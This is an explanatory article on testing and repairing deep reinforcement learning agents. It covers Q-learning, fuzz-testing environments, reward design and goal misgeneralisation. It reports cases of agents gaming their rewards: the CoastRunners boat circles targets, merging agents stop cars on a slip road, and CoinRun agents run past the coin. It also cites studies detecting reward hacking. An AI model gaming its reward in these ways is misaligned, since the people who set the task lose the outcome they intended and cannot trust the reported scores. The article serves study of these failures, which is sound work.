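# Testing and repairing undesirable behaviour in deep reinforcement learning agents

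## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what does it mean to test and repair one?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act. The network receives a description of its situation and picks an action, and its environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network to maximise the total reward. The trained network, acting in its environment, is the agent. Engineers use the method for robots, games and driving, and AI companies use it on language models. In an early success, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained one network design on seven Atari games using the screen images, the score and the list of legal moves. The design beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

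An agent can score highly and still do things its makers would reject. Testing an agent means running it in chosen situations to look for such behaviour. Repairing it means changing the trained network to remove the bad behaviour while preserving the good.

### A room with lava

In one room of Minigrid, a family of simple grid worlds, the agent starts in one corner and has to reach a green square in another. A river of lava with one safe gap runs across the room. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. Each run from a starting state, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into the lava or runs out of time. According to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page, the agent's reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus a deduction for the steps taken, and its reward for failing is 0, whether it falls into the lava or runs out of time.

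Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model with five parts:

- the states, here the agent's position and heading and the layout of the room;
- the actions, here the two turns and the step forward;
- the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- the reward function, which attaches a number to what the agent does in a state;
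- the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In the lava room, every action has one certain result. On a slippery floor, a step forward might sometimes move the agent sideways, and the transition function would give the probability of each result.

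A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when the discount factor γ is 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours the shorter path, even if that path runs beside the lava. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

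The value function Q(s, a) is the average return an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Given the Q values of the best possible policy, an agent can act well simply by taking the action with the highest Q value in each state.

### One turn of the training loop

Nobody has those values at the start, so the training program has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agents, does it one step at a time. When action a leads from state s to state s′ and brings reward r, the program moves its old estimate towards that reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

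Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η sets how far the estimate moves, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Murphy traces the update on a strip of three squares with an exit at each end. One exit gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, so the second can stand for lava. All estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode the agent happens to leave by the rewarded exit, and the estimate for its last step becomes 1. Value then spreads backwards from the goal. The step before gets 0.9 in the second episode, and the step before that, from the square beside the lava, gets 0.81 in the third. In the fifth episode a random move takes the agent into the lava, and the estimate for that move stays at 0. The agent learns no penalty for lava, and avoids it because moving away has a higher estimate, 0.81.

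A table of values is enough for three squares, but there are far too many possible camera images to give each its own entry. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a network that takes in the state and outputs one Q value for each action. Unlike a change to one table entry, a correction meant for one situation can change the network's output in others, because the network uses the same weights for every state.

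The training loop of Mnih and colleagues, moved to the lava room, runs like this:

1. The agent receives the current state. With a small probability it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q.
2. The environment returns a reward and the next state.
3. The program stores this experience, the four items (s, a, r, s′), in a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
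4. The program draws a small random batch from the buffer, 32 experiences in the Atari work, and computes a target for each: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), or simply r if the episode ended there.
5. The program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the network's Q values closer to the targets, and the loop starts again.

The buffer lets each experience be used in many updates and breaks up runs of near-identical steps. Mnih and colleagues explain that without it, if the best action at the moment is to move left, the training data will soon come mostly from the left-hand side, and the network may get stuck or diverge. Their buffer kept the latest million frames and sampled from them with equal probability. They acknowledged that this gives important experiences no extra weight, so a fall into lava would count as much as an uneventful step. The buffer also matters after training, because people often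 repair agents by choosing what goes into it.

### Where testers try their methods

Five environments recur in the research on testing and repair. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) uses Super Mario Bros. and Minigrid. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the other three to compare fuzzers, which are programs that test by generating and mutating large numbers of inputs.

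| Environment | What the agent has to do | What the testers count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | Run and jump to the end of a level of the Nintendo game | Losing a life |
| Minigrid | Reach a goal in a grid of rooms, some with doors or lava | Entering lava |
| MountainCar | Rock an underpowered car back and forth until it climbs out of a valley | Not passing the target position within 200 steps |
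| BipedalWalker | Walk a two-legged robot over rough ground | Falling over within 300 steps |
| CARLA | Drive a car through simulated city traffic | Colliding, or not arriving within 200 steps |

Like the tasks, the agents vary. The MountainCar agent is a Q-network of the kind just described, with about 134,000 weights. The CARLA agent has 1.5 million weights and was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

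### How this differs from testing ordinary software

Testing a learned policy has little in common with testing a sorting routine, where a programmer knows the right output for any input, calls the routine once and compares. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) points out that training produces the logic a programmer would otherwise have coded, and that no document lists the correct action for each state. Whether it is right to turn left on a given square of the lava room depends on what the agent does next, so a tester can usually judge only the whole run, against a criterion such as "never enters lava". Whatever determines whether a test passes is called the test oracle.

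The delay between an action and its consequences makes matters worse. In an Atari game, the score may not reflect an action until thousands of steps later. A car that takes a bend too fast leaves the road some time afterwards, and by then every available action may be bad. Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on verifying neural networks covers single calls to the network, as for an image classifier, which leaves out how decisions build on one another.

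The environment, the policy or both may be random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. For this reason ordinary unit testing does not apply, according to *ProbTest* (2025), a work on testing programs that involve probability. Tappler and colleagues advise running each test case several times, which yields a failure rate. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead defines a test case as a pair, x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes every random draw in the simulator. The same policy then produces the same run every time, and the oracle maps that run to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. The result is reproducible, but it covers only one set of random draws.

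The tester mainly controls the test configuration, which is the starting state together with the settings of the environment. In CARLA it is a list of 66 numbers that cover the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give the example of a spaceship agent that lands well in ideal conditions but crashes when the gravity or the slope of the ground changes a little. For the test to be fair, the configuration must also be solvable, because failure in a lava room with no gap would show nothing about the agent.

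Testing every configuration is infeasible, and even sampling them can be slow. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, twelve hours of random testing on the same hardware covered about 445,000 test cases in BipedalWalker and about 2,400 in CARLA.

### Failures and faults

A failure is a run in which the agent does something the tester counts as wrong. A fault is the defect in the policy that produces failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) defines a fault similarly, as a problem in the policy that may lead to failure when the agent runs. Papers use these terms loosely, though. The same paper also calls a run that breaks a requirement a "functional fault", and many testing papers call any failure a "crash", even when the failure is only that a car doesn't get out of a valley.

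The distinction between faults and failures matters because testers see only failures. A fault in a conventional program is usually in a line that a programmer can correct, but a fault in a policy lies somewhere in the weights, and testers have to infer it from the runs that go wrong. The number of failing runs is a poor guide to the number of faults. One fuzzer in the comparison by Kang and colleagues found, on average, 11,945 distinct failures of a single BipedalWalker agent, yet when the researchers grouped the failing runs by how the robot moved, they got about 13 clusters. In samples from one cluster, the robot tipped forwards from an unsteady stance at low speed; in samples from another, it fell backwards after a failed recovery. There may not be exactly 13 faults, but the true number is probably much closer to 13 than to 12,000. Testers can also undercount faults, because two collisions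 with the same obstacle may look alike even when one comes from misjudging the scene and the other from reacting too slowly.

Most testers look for safety failures. A run can also be safe but needlessly poor, as when an agent takes a long detour. *Learning from the Test* (2026) covers both kinds of failure. Poor runs are harder to judge because there is no clear oracle for how well the agent could have done.

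### What counts as a repair

When a trained agent performs badly, developers commonly adjust the reward or the training settings and retrain it from scratch. Tappler and colleagues compare this to rewriting a whole program every time a test fails. A repair instead starts from the trained weights and has to stop the known failures while preserving the rest of the agent's behaviour. Tappler and colleagues attempted this by collecting examples of safe behaviour near the states where the agent failed and training the agent further on them.

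The second requirement is harder to meet because the agent uses the same weights in every situation. Extra training that teaches it to avoid one stretch of lava may also change what it does at a doorway it used to pass through without trouble. A new failure on a case the agent handled correctly before the repair is called a regression fault.

Repairing an agent does not always take much less training than starting again. In the Mario experiments, the original training took 15,000 episodes. The search for good examples took 5,000 episodes and one round of repair took another 5,000, so a second round would bring the total to 15,000. Developers who start again may also have to do so more than once. But the stronger argument for repair is probably that it starts with an agent that already behaves well in most states, whereas a newly trained one may have different faults in states nobody has tested.

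A runtime guard overrides or blocks the policy's actions while the agent runs, without changing the policy's weights. In the lava room, a guard could block any step forward when the next square is lava, so the agent would never burn. But the policy would still have the fault, and an agent that kept choosing the blocked step would stand at the edge until time ran out. The guard's designer must also be able to recognise danger in advance, which is simple on a grid but much harder in traffic.

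Kang and colleagues chose agents with low failure rates to test. Across 1,000 random configurations, the MountainCar agent failed in 1.1% of cases, the BipedalWalker agent in 1.6% and the CARLA agent in 7.2%. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), a well-trained agent's reward stays high almost everywhere, so it offers little guidance to a search for failures. Why do faults survive in agents that were rewarded for succeeding? How can testers find failures this rare? And does a repair work in situations that weren't used to make it?

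## Why does maximising reward leave bad behaviour in place?

Bad behaviour persists after reward training for at least four reasons. The reward may measure something other than what its designers wanted. Failures may be so rare that they barely change the average return. Two policies may earn the same return but behave differently, so the reward does not favour the safer one. Finally, the intended goal and another goal may coincide in every training level, so the agent can learn the wrong one even if the reward is correct. Rewriting the reward can correct what it measures and give different returns to some policies that previously earned the same. It helps much less with rare failures, and hardly at all when the training levels are the problem.

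### The reward measures the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The OpenAI researchers assumed that the score would reflect that aim and trained the agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored 20% more, on average, than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

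The boat succeeded in maximising points by circling, and longer training would only have made it better at circling. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and warns that shaping rewards can change which policy is best. The exception is potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives every state a score Φ for how promising it is and rewards each step by the change in that score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) when there is no discounting. When a boat circles back to its starting point, its gains and losses cancel, so it earns no net shaping reward.

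CoastRunners is an anecdote about one agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested systematically whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For these tasks they wrote nine flawed rewards, which they called proxies, and paired each with a "true" reward. Some proxies weighted the right considerations wrongly, while others replaced one quantity with another; one, for example, substituted speed for journey time. The researchers trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward, using networks whose number of weights varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

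In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, which the researchers call a phase transition. The clearest example is a motorway junction, where the agent controls cars joining from a slip road and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

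When the proxy reward is average speed, stopping a car can earn a higher reward than letting it merge. If ten cars all slow to 25 metres per second so that one can merge, their average speed is 25. If one car stops and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27. The average journey gets much longer because the people in the stopped car do not arrive, but the proxy doesn't measure journey time.

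Testing only the smaller networks would have given a developer little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each agent's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

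Checking that the proxy tracks the true reward would not have been enough either. In most cases the two were strongly and positively correlated, even in the runs of fully trained agents that were exploiting the difference. A correlation only describes the runs an agent happens to produce, so it doesn't show what a stronger agent will do.

Pan and colleagues chose their proxies to study misspecification, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards go wrong. Some of the flaws were harmless. In Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and so earned more points under the game's own scoring, although a few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The researchers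 counted this as a loss because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, but this is debatable, since a richer patient might consider the result an improvement.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and judged that the agent was gaming its reward in 21.3% of them. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, because the researchers designed three of their 15 environments to provoke such behaviour and a panel of five experts defined each task's true objective for the study. For simulated robots, the objectives included energy efficiency, so a robot that ran fast and wasted energy might count as gaming a reward that did not include energy use. Still, flawed rewards clearly occur outside old video games too. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run for language-model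 agents during which the team merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments, though some of these repaired broken tasks rather than exploitable rewards.

If someone can write a better reward, it fixes this kind of fault almost by definition. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It also warned that inference could go wrong, because an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as minor everywhere.

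### Rare failures barely change the average

Now suppose the reward is right. An agent earns 100 on average for a successful episode and −100 for a crash, and it crashes once in 10,000 episodes. Its expected return is

0.9999 × 100 + 0.0001 × (−100) = 99.98

An agent that never crashed would get 100, so the crashes cost 0.02.

That difference is almost impossible to see in an average. Suppose returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 1,000 evaluation episodes then has a standard error, its typical distance from the true mean, of 10/√1,000, or about 0.32. This is sixteen times the difference itself, and shrinking it to 0.01 would take a million episodes. Counting crashes takes far fewer episodes than averaging returns. About 30,000 episodes give a 95% chance of at least one crash, but 1,000 give a chance of only about 10%.

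Training can also miss rare crashes. If a policy crashes in one of every 10,000 episodes on average, a batch of 2,048 training episodes has about an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁴⁸) of containing a crash. In the other four-fifths of batches, nothing pushes the policy away from the behaviour that leads to a crash. When a batch does contain a crash, it is usually only one of the 2,048 episodes.

Raising the penalty does not solve the problem. At −1,000,000 per crash, the expected return falls by about 100 instead of 0.02, but four batches in five still contain no crash, and the rest cause sudden, large changes to the weights. Policy-gradient methods, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, use sampled episodes to estimate the direction in which to change the weights. A lemma in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that if only an event of probability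 ε carries any reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of that estimate is at most √ε per episode.

To apply the lemma here, we ignore the variation among successes and subtract 100 from every return, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A success then earns 0, and only a crash earns anything else. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most 0.01, so it takes at least about 10,000 episodes for the signal to match the noise. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, because a larger penalty increases the signal and the noise by the same factor.

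Some training methods weaken the signal further. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on route planning for self-driving cars, examines a common one called Group Relative Policy Optimization. This method samples a group of attempts at the same situation, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In this planner, an unsafe attempt gets a reward of zero, which widens the spread of rewards in its group. Dividing by the larger spread gives groups with unsafe driving less weight than groups in which every attempt was safe.

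Real agents can fail as rarely as the one in the calculation. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using just under 300,000 episodes. The median agent of the five they tested fell once in 110,000 episodes, and testing it from random starting positions would have taken 77 hours, on average, to find one fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent saved at different points in training. Thirty-six of them never fell during a random evaluation that ran for longer than the training had, so that evaluation gave no way to choose among those 36. The versions did differ, because a more efficient evaluation method picked out one that was more than three times as reliable.

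Rarity cannot explain every fault, though. Even the most reliable of the three agents that Kang and colleagues tested failed in 1.1% of random configurations. At that rate, a batch of 2,048 episodes would contain about 22 failures if training used similar configurations. The agents' failures had probably occurred many times in training without being corrected, so there must have been another cause, such as a network too small or a training run too short to handle the hard cases.

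Starting more training episodes from dangerous situations helps with rare failures by making them more common in training. Another option is to maximise something other than average reward. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, note that two policies can have the same mean reward and very different chances of a rare outcome. Their method trains a policy to exceed randomly chosen reward thresholds, which gives more weight to rare successes. A method aimed at rare crashes would have to give more weight to low rewards instead.

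### Different policies can earn the same return

Even an agent that never crashes in training may have learned a policy its designers would not have chosen. Suppose the lava in the Minigrid room runs from top to bottom, with one gap in the lowest row, and the agent starts at the top left, facing right. It can go right until it reaches the lava and then down beside it to the gap, or down the left wall and then right through the gap. Both routes cover the same number of squares and need two turns, so they earn the same return.

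A designer would prefer the agent to keep to the wall. If the floor later became slippery, an agent on the bank would be in danger for most of its walk, while one by the wall would be in danger only near the gap. But training on a dry floor doesn't favour either route. Which one the agent learns depends on the random weights the network starts with and the random moves the agent makes early in training.

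*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that one objective can have several optimal policies that visit different states or take different actions. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses trained policies that behave in qualitatively different ways despite identical training conditions, and introduces a method for making separate training runs more alike. Consistency helps a developer change one thing and see its effect, but it does not make the shared behaviour safe, since matching agents may all do the same unsafe thing, such as walking along the bank.

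Exact ties are probably uncommon outside grid worlds, but near-ties cause the same problem. The evaluation described above had a standard error of 0.32, so a developer could not reliably tell apart two policies whose true returns differed by a tenth of a point. Carmel and Katz (2023) note in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that two models with similar reward scores may be quite different, because a reward usually captures general trends and does not rule out particular behaviours. One of their examples is Aurora, a generally successful network traffic controller that sometimes slows down when the network has spare capacity.

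A better reward can break a tie once somebody has noticed it. In the lava room, a small penalty for each step beside lava would be enough, because both routes would incur it at the gap but only the route along the bank would incur it all the way down. But the designer has to know in advance which difference matters, and an agent might exploit each added term. Nobody seems to have counted how many faults in trained agents come from such ties.

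### The training levels never separated two goals

CoinRun is a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different computer-generated levels, but in all of them the coin sat against a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged and jumped well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

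The reward was correct, but in the training levels an agent that headed for the coin and an agent that headed right would behave identically. They would therefore earn the same reward on those levels under any reward function. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal. They contrast it with the more familiar case in which an agent in a new situation stops doing anything sensible.

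The agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to head right, since both goals fitted the training levels equally well. To test which they had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to these values, so the two networks had learned different wrong goals in the same training run.

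When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the tests. Placing it at random in more levels helped further.

Other tasks may need more than 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which a mouse could confuse two goals, and varied the share of training levels where the goals differed. In one game the mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. After ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

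They also proved that a small share of levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels distinguishes the goals, and training ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at that policy. The same calculation applies to rare crashes, with episodes in place of levels. The theorem shows only that an agent can learn the wrong goal. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training method.

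It is hard to guess which feature of a goal an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. By contrast, shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour.

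Brown and Young's agents chose between pairs of objects fairly consistently, although the reward had never specified how to make that choice. For each agent, the researchers fitted a score for each object to some of the agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. An agent can therefore have stable preferences that nobody trained it to have and that no training episode would reveal.

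Those preferences can also outlast further training. Brown and Young trained most of their agents in a second stage with a new target object. The agents still favoured features of the first target afterwards, even when the new target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red and made it less attracted to the new shape than it would otherwise have been. Repairing an agent with a few new examples may likewise strengthen the wrong preference if those examples still share the misleading feature.

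The remedy is to change which levels the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which a second program, the adversary, more often picks levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels. With these methods, it was enough for distinguishing levels to make up 1% of the levels in the corner game, instead of 10%. But the adversary has to be able to find or create such levels, the reward has to be correct on them, and the adversary has to estimate regret well. In the game with keys and chests, one version estimated regret so badly that ordinary random training did better.

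All of these experimenters deliberately made the two goals coincide, so their results show how goal misgeneralisation arises but not how often it happens by accident. Langosco and colleagues argue that the conditions for it are easy to meet, because most real tasks need varied training and have many features that correlate with the goal.

### Telling the causes apart

The return on a failing run is a good first clue to whether the reward is at fault. The CoastRunners boat scored highly while it misbehaved, which suggests a faulty reward. An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun scores badly on the same reward it was trained on, so rewriting the reward is unlikely to help.

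When the return is low, the developer can check the training record for similar situations. If they appeared only rarely, rarity is the likely cause. If they never appeared, and some feature always accompanied the goal, the agent may have learned to follow that feature instead. The developer can test this by moving the goal away from the feature in a few test levels. To check for a suspected tie, the developer can retrain with different random starting weights and see whether the behaviour changes while the average return stays the same.

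These checks will not always identify a single cause. For example, a CoinRun agent trained with the coin out of place in one level in a thousand has learned the wrong goal because the levels that would have corrected it were rare.

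## Can a reward be written that rules the bad behaviour out?

The obvious way to correct an agent's bad behaviour is to add a penalty for it and train again, and in principle this can work. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that in a control task with failure states, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy avoid failure whenever it can. Any larger penalty also works, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact value.

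The theorem applies to the optimal policy, which training may never reach if failures are rare. It also assumes that somebody has identified the failure. In published work, designers have often chosen penalties far too small.

### What published driving rewards allow

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents and examined ten of them closely. They devised eight checks, most of which need only the reward and some arithmetic.

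| Check | A reward fails if | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | It pays for a way of driving, not an outcome, with no proof that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely offered a proof |
| Ranking | It ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 |
| Risk | It makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate people would not tolerate | 9 of 9, one of them for a racing game |
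| Loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that it encourages | One car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of the best line |
| Missing outcomes | It leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Its designers tuned it until the agent behaved | All 8 teams that described their process |
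| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions the researchers could calculate gave more reward to the car that crashed.

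The risk check adds a successful trip. There is some chance of success, p, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

The same calculation applies to newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle. If a parked car gets 0 and we leave out the step-by-step rewards, p is 10/35, or about 29%. Setting out therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if the car crashes on 70% of its trips. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and deducts 50 for a collision, so under the same assumptions the break-even crash rate is 67%.

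Knox and colleagues compared the break-even crash rates with the crash rates of human drivers. They chose a very lenient standard, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, whose crash rate they roughly estimated by multiplying the sober rate by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest broke even at a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers.

These figures do not mean that the trained cars crash that often. Under all but the strangest of these rewards, an agent that crashes less still earns more. But the penalty determines how much crash risk an agent can accept in exchange for other things, such as arriving at all, and with these penalties, taking very dangerous risks can increase its total reward.

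If the reward for arriving is 25, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 2.5 million for the agent to break even at one crash in 100,000 trips. A common objection is that an agent in early training, which crashes constantly, would then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

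### Tuning a reward until the agent behaves

In practice, designers change the reward, look at how the agent behaves, and change it again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 22 of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. They studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

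A reward here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

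Changing the algorithm caused similar problems. One reward gave a total true score over training of about 232,000 with a variant of deep Q-learning, but 107 with a policy-gradient method called A2C. So a developer who has patched a reward until one agent behaves can't assume it will work with another algorithm. There was also a hint that the tuning may be unnecessary, since for A2C and Proximal Policy Optimization, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score itself.

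Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to build the best agent they could. Sixteen submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1.0), being both was worst (−1.0), and being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good (0.3). Under that reward, the best plan is to stand at the water and drink forever. Each sip earns 0.3, while an agent that goes for food will get thirsty and lose 1 for each step back to the water while it is still hungry.

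Most participants made this kind of mistake by rating how good each state was without adding up the reward an agent could collect by staying there. The mistake was also easy to miss, since 25 of the 30 rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

The study's other headline figure, that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards, deserves less weight. Overfitting here means that a reward the participant had tried and dropped did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. But the participants were competing to do well with their own algorithm, so they had no reason to care about the other three.

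Language models now do much of this trial and error. They write the reward as code, train a policy on it, read the results and revise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and reports that their rewards typically lead to far higher benchmark scores than human-written ones. But a policy can score well and still behave unnaturally. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much reward.

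The raters were two of the researchers, and a strange gait is not always a fault. A clearer case of bad behaviour is a robot trained to scratch a patient's arm, which scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automating the search makes it easier to find a reward that satisfies the judge, so the quality of the judge matters more.

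### Some tasks have no Markov reward

In the cases so far, the right reward existed and the designers missed it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no Markov reward is right. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on what happened earlier. The researchers describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, and the right reward is one under which every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one.

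A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows why. A delivery robot circles a building and meets people at a doorway and a corner on each lap. Each time, it can pass them on the left or right. People get used to a robot that always keeps left or always keeps right, but they bump into one that switches. So the acceptable policies are LL and RR, and the unacceptable ones are LR and RL.

If the state records only where the robot is, a Markov reward comes down to four numbers: D_L and D_R for passing left or right at the doorway, and C_L and C_R for the corner. Per lap, the policies earn:

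LL + RR = (D_L + C_L) + (D_R + C_R)

LR + RL = (D_L + C_R) + (D_R + C_L)

LL and RR together earn the same total as LR and RL together. If LL and RR each earned more than LR and RL, their total would have to be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. The argument still holds with discounting, which changes only how much each place counts.

If the state also records which side the robot used last, a penalty for switching sides solves the problem. But the designer has to notice that the task needs this information, and the agent has to have access to it.

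Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some tasks with no Markov reward under nearly every setting they tried. The share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, there is a reward for any choice of acceptable policies.

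Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known finite environment, or determines that none exists. They show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. It may therefore be impossible to write one reward that still works when gravity or the road surface changes.

### When a simpler reward is safe

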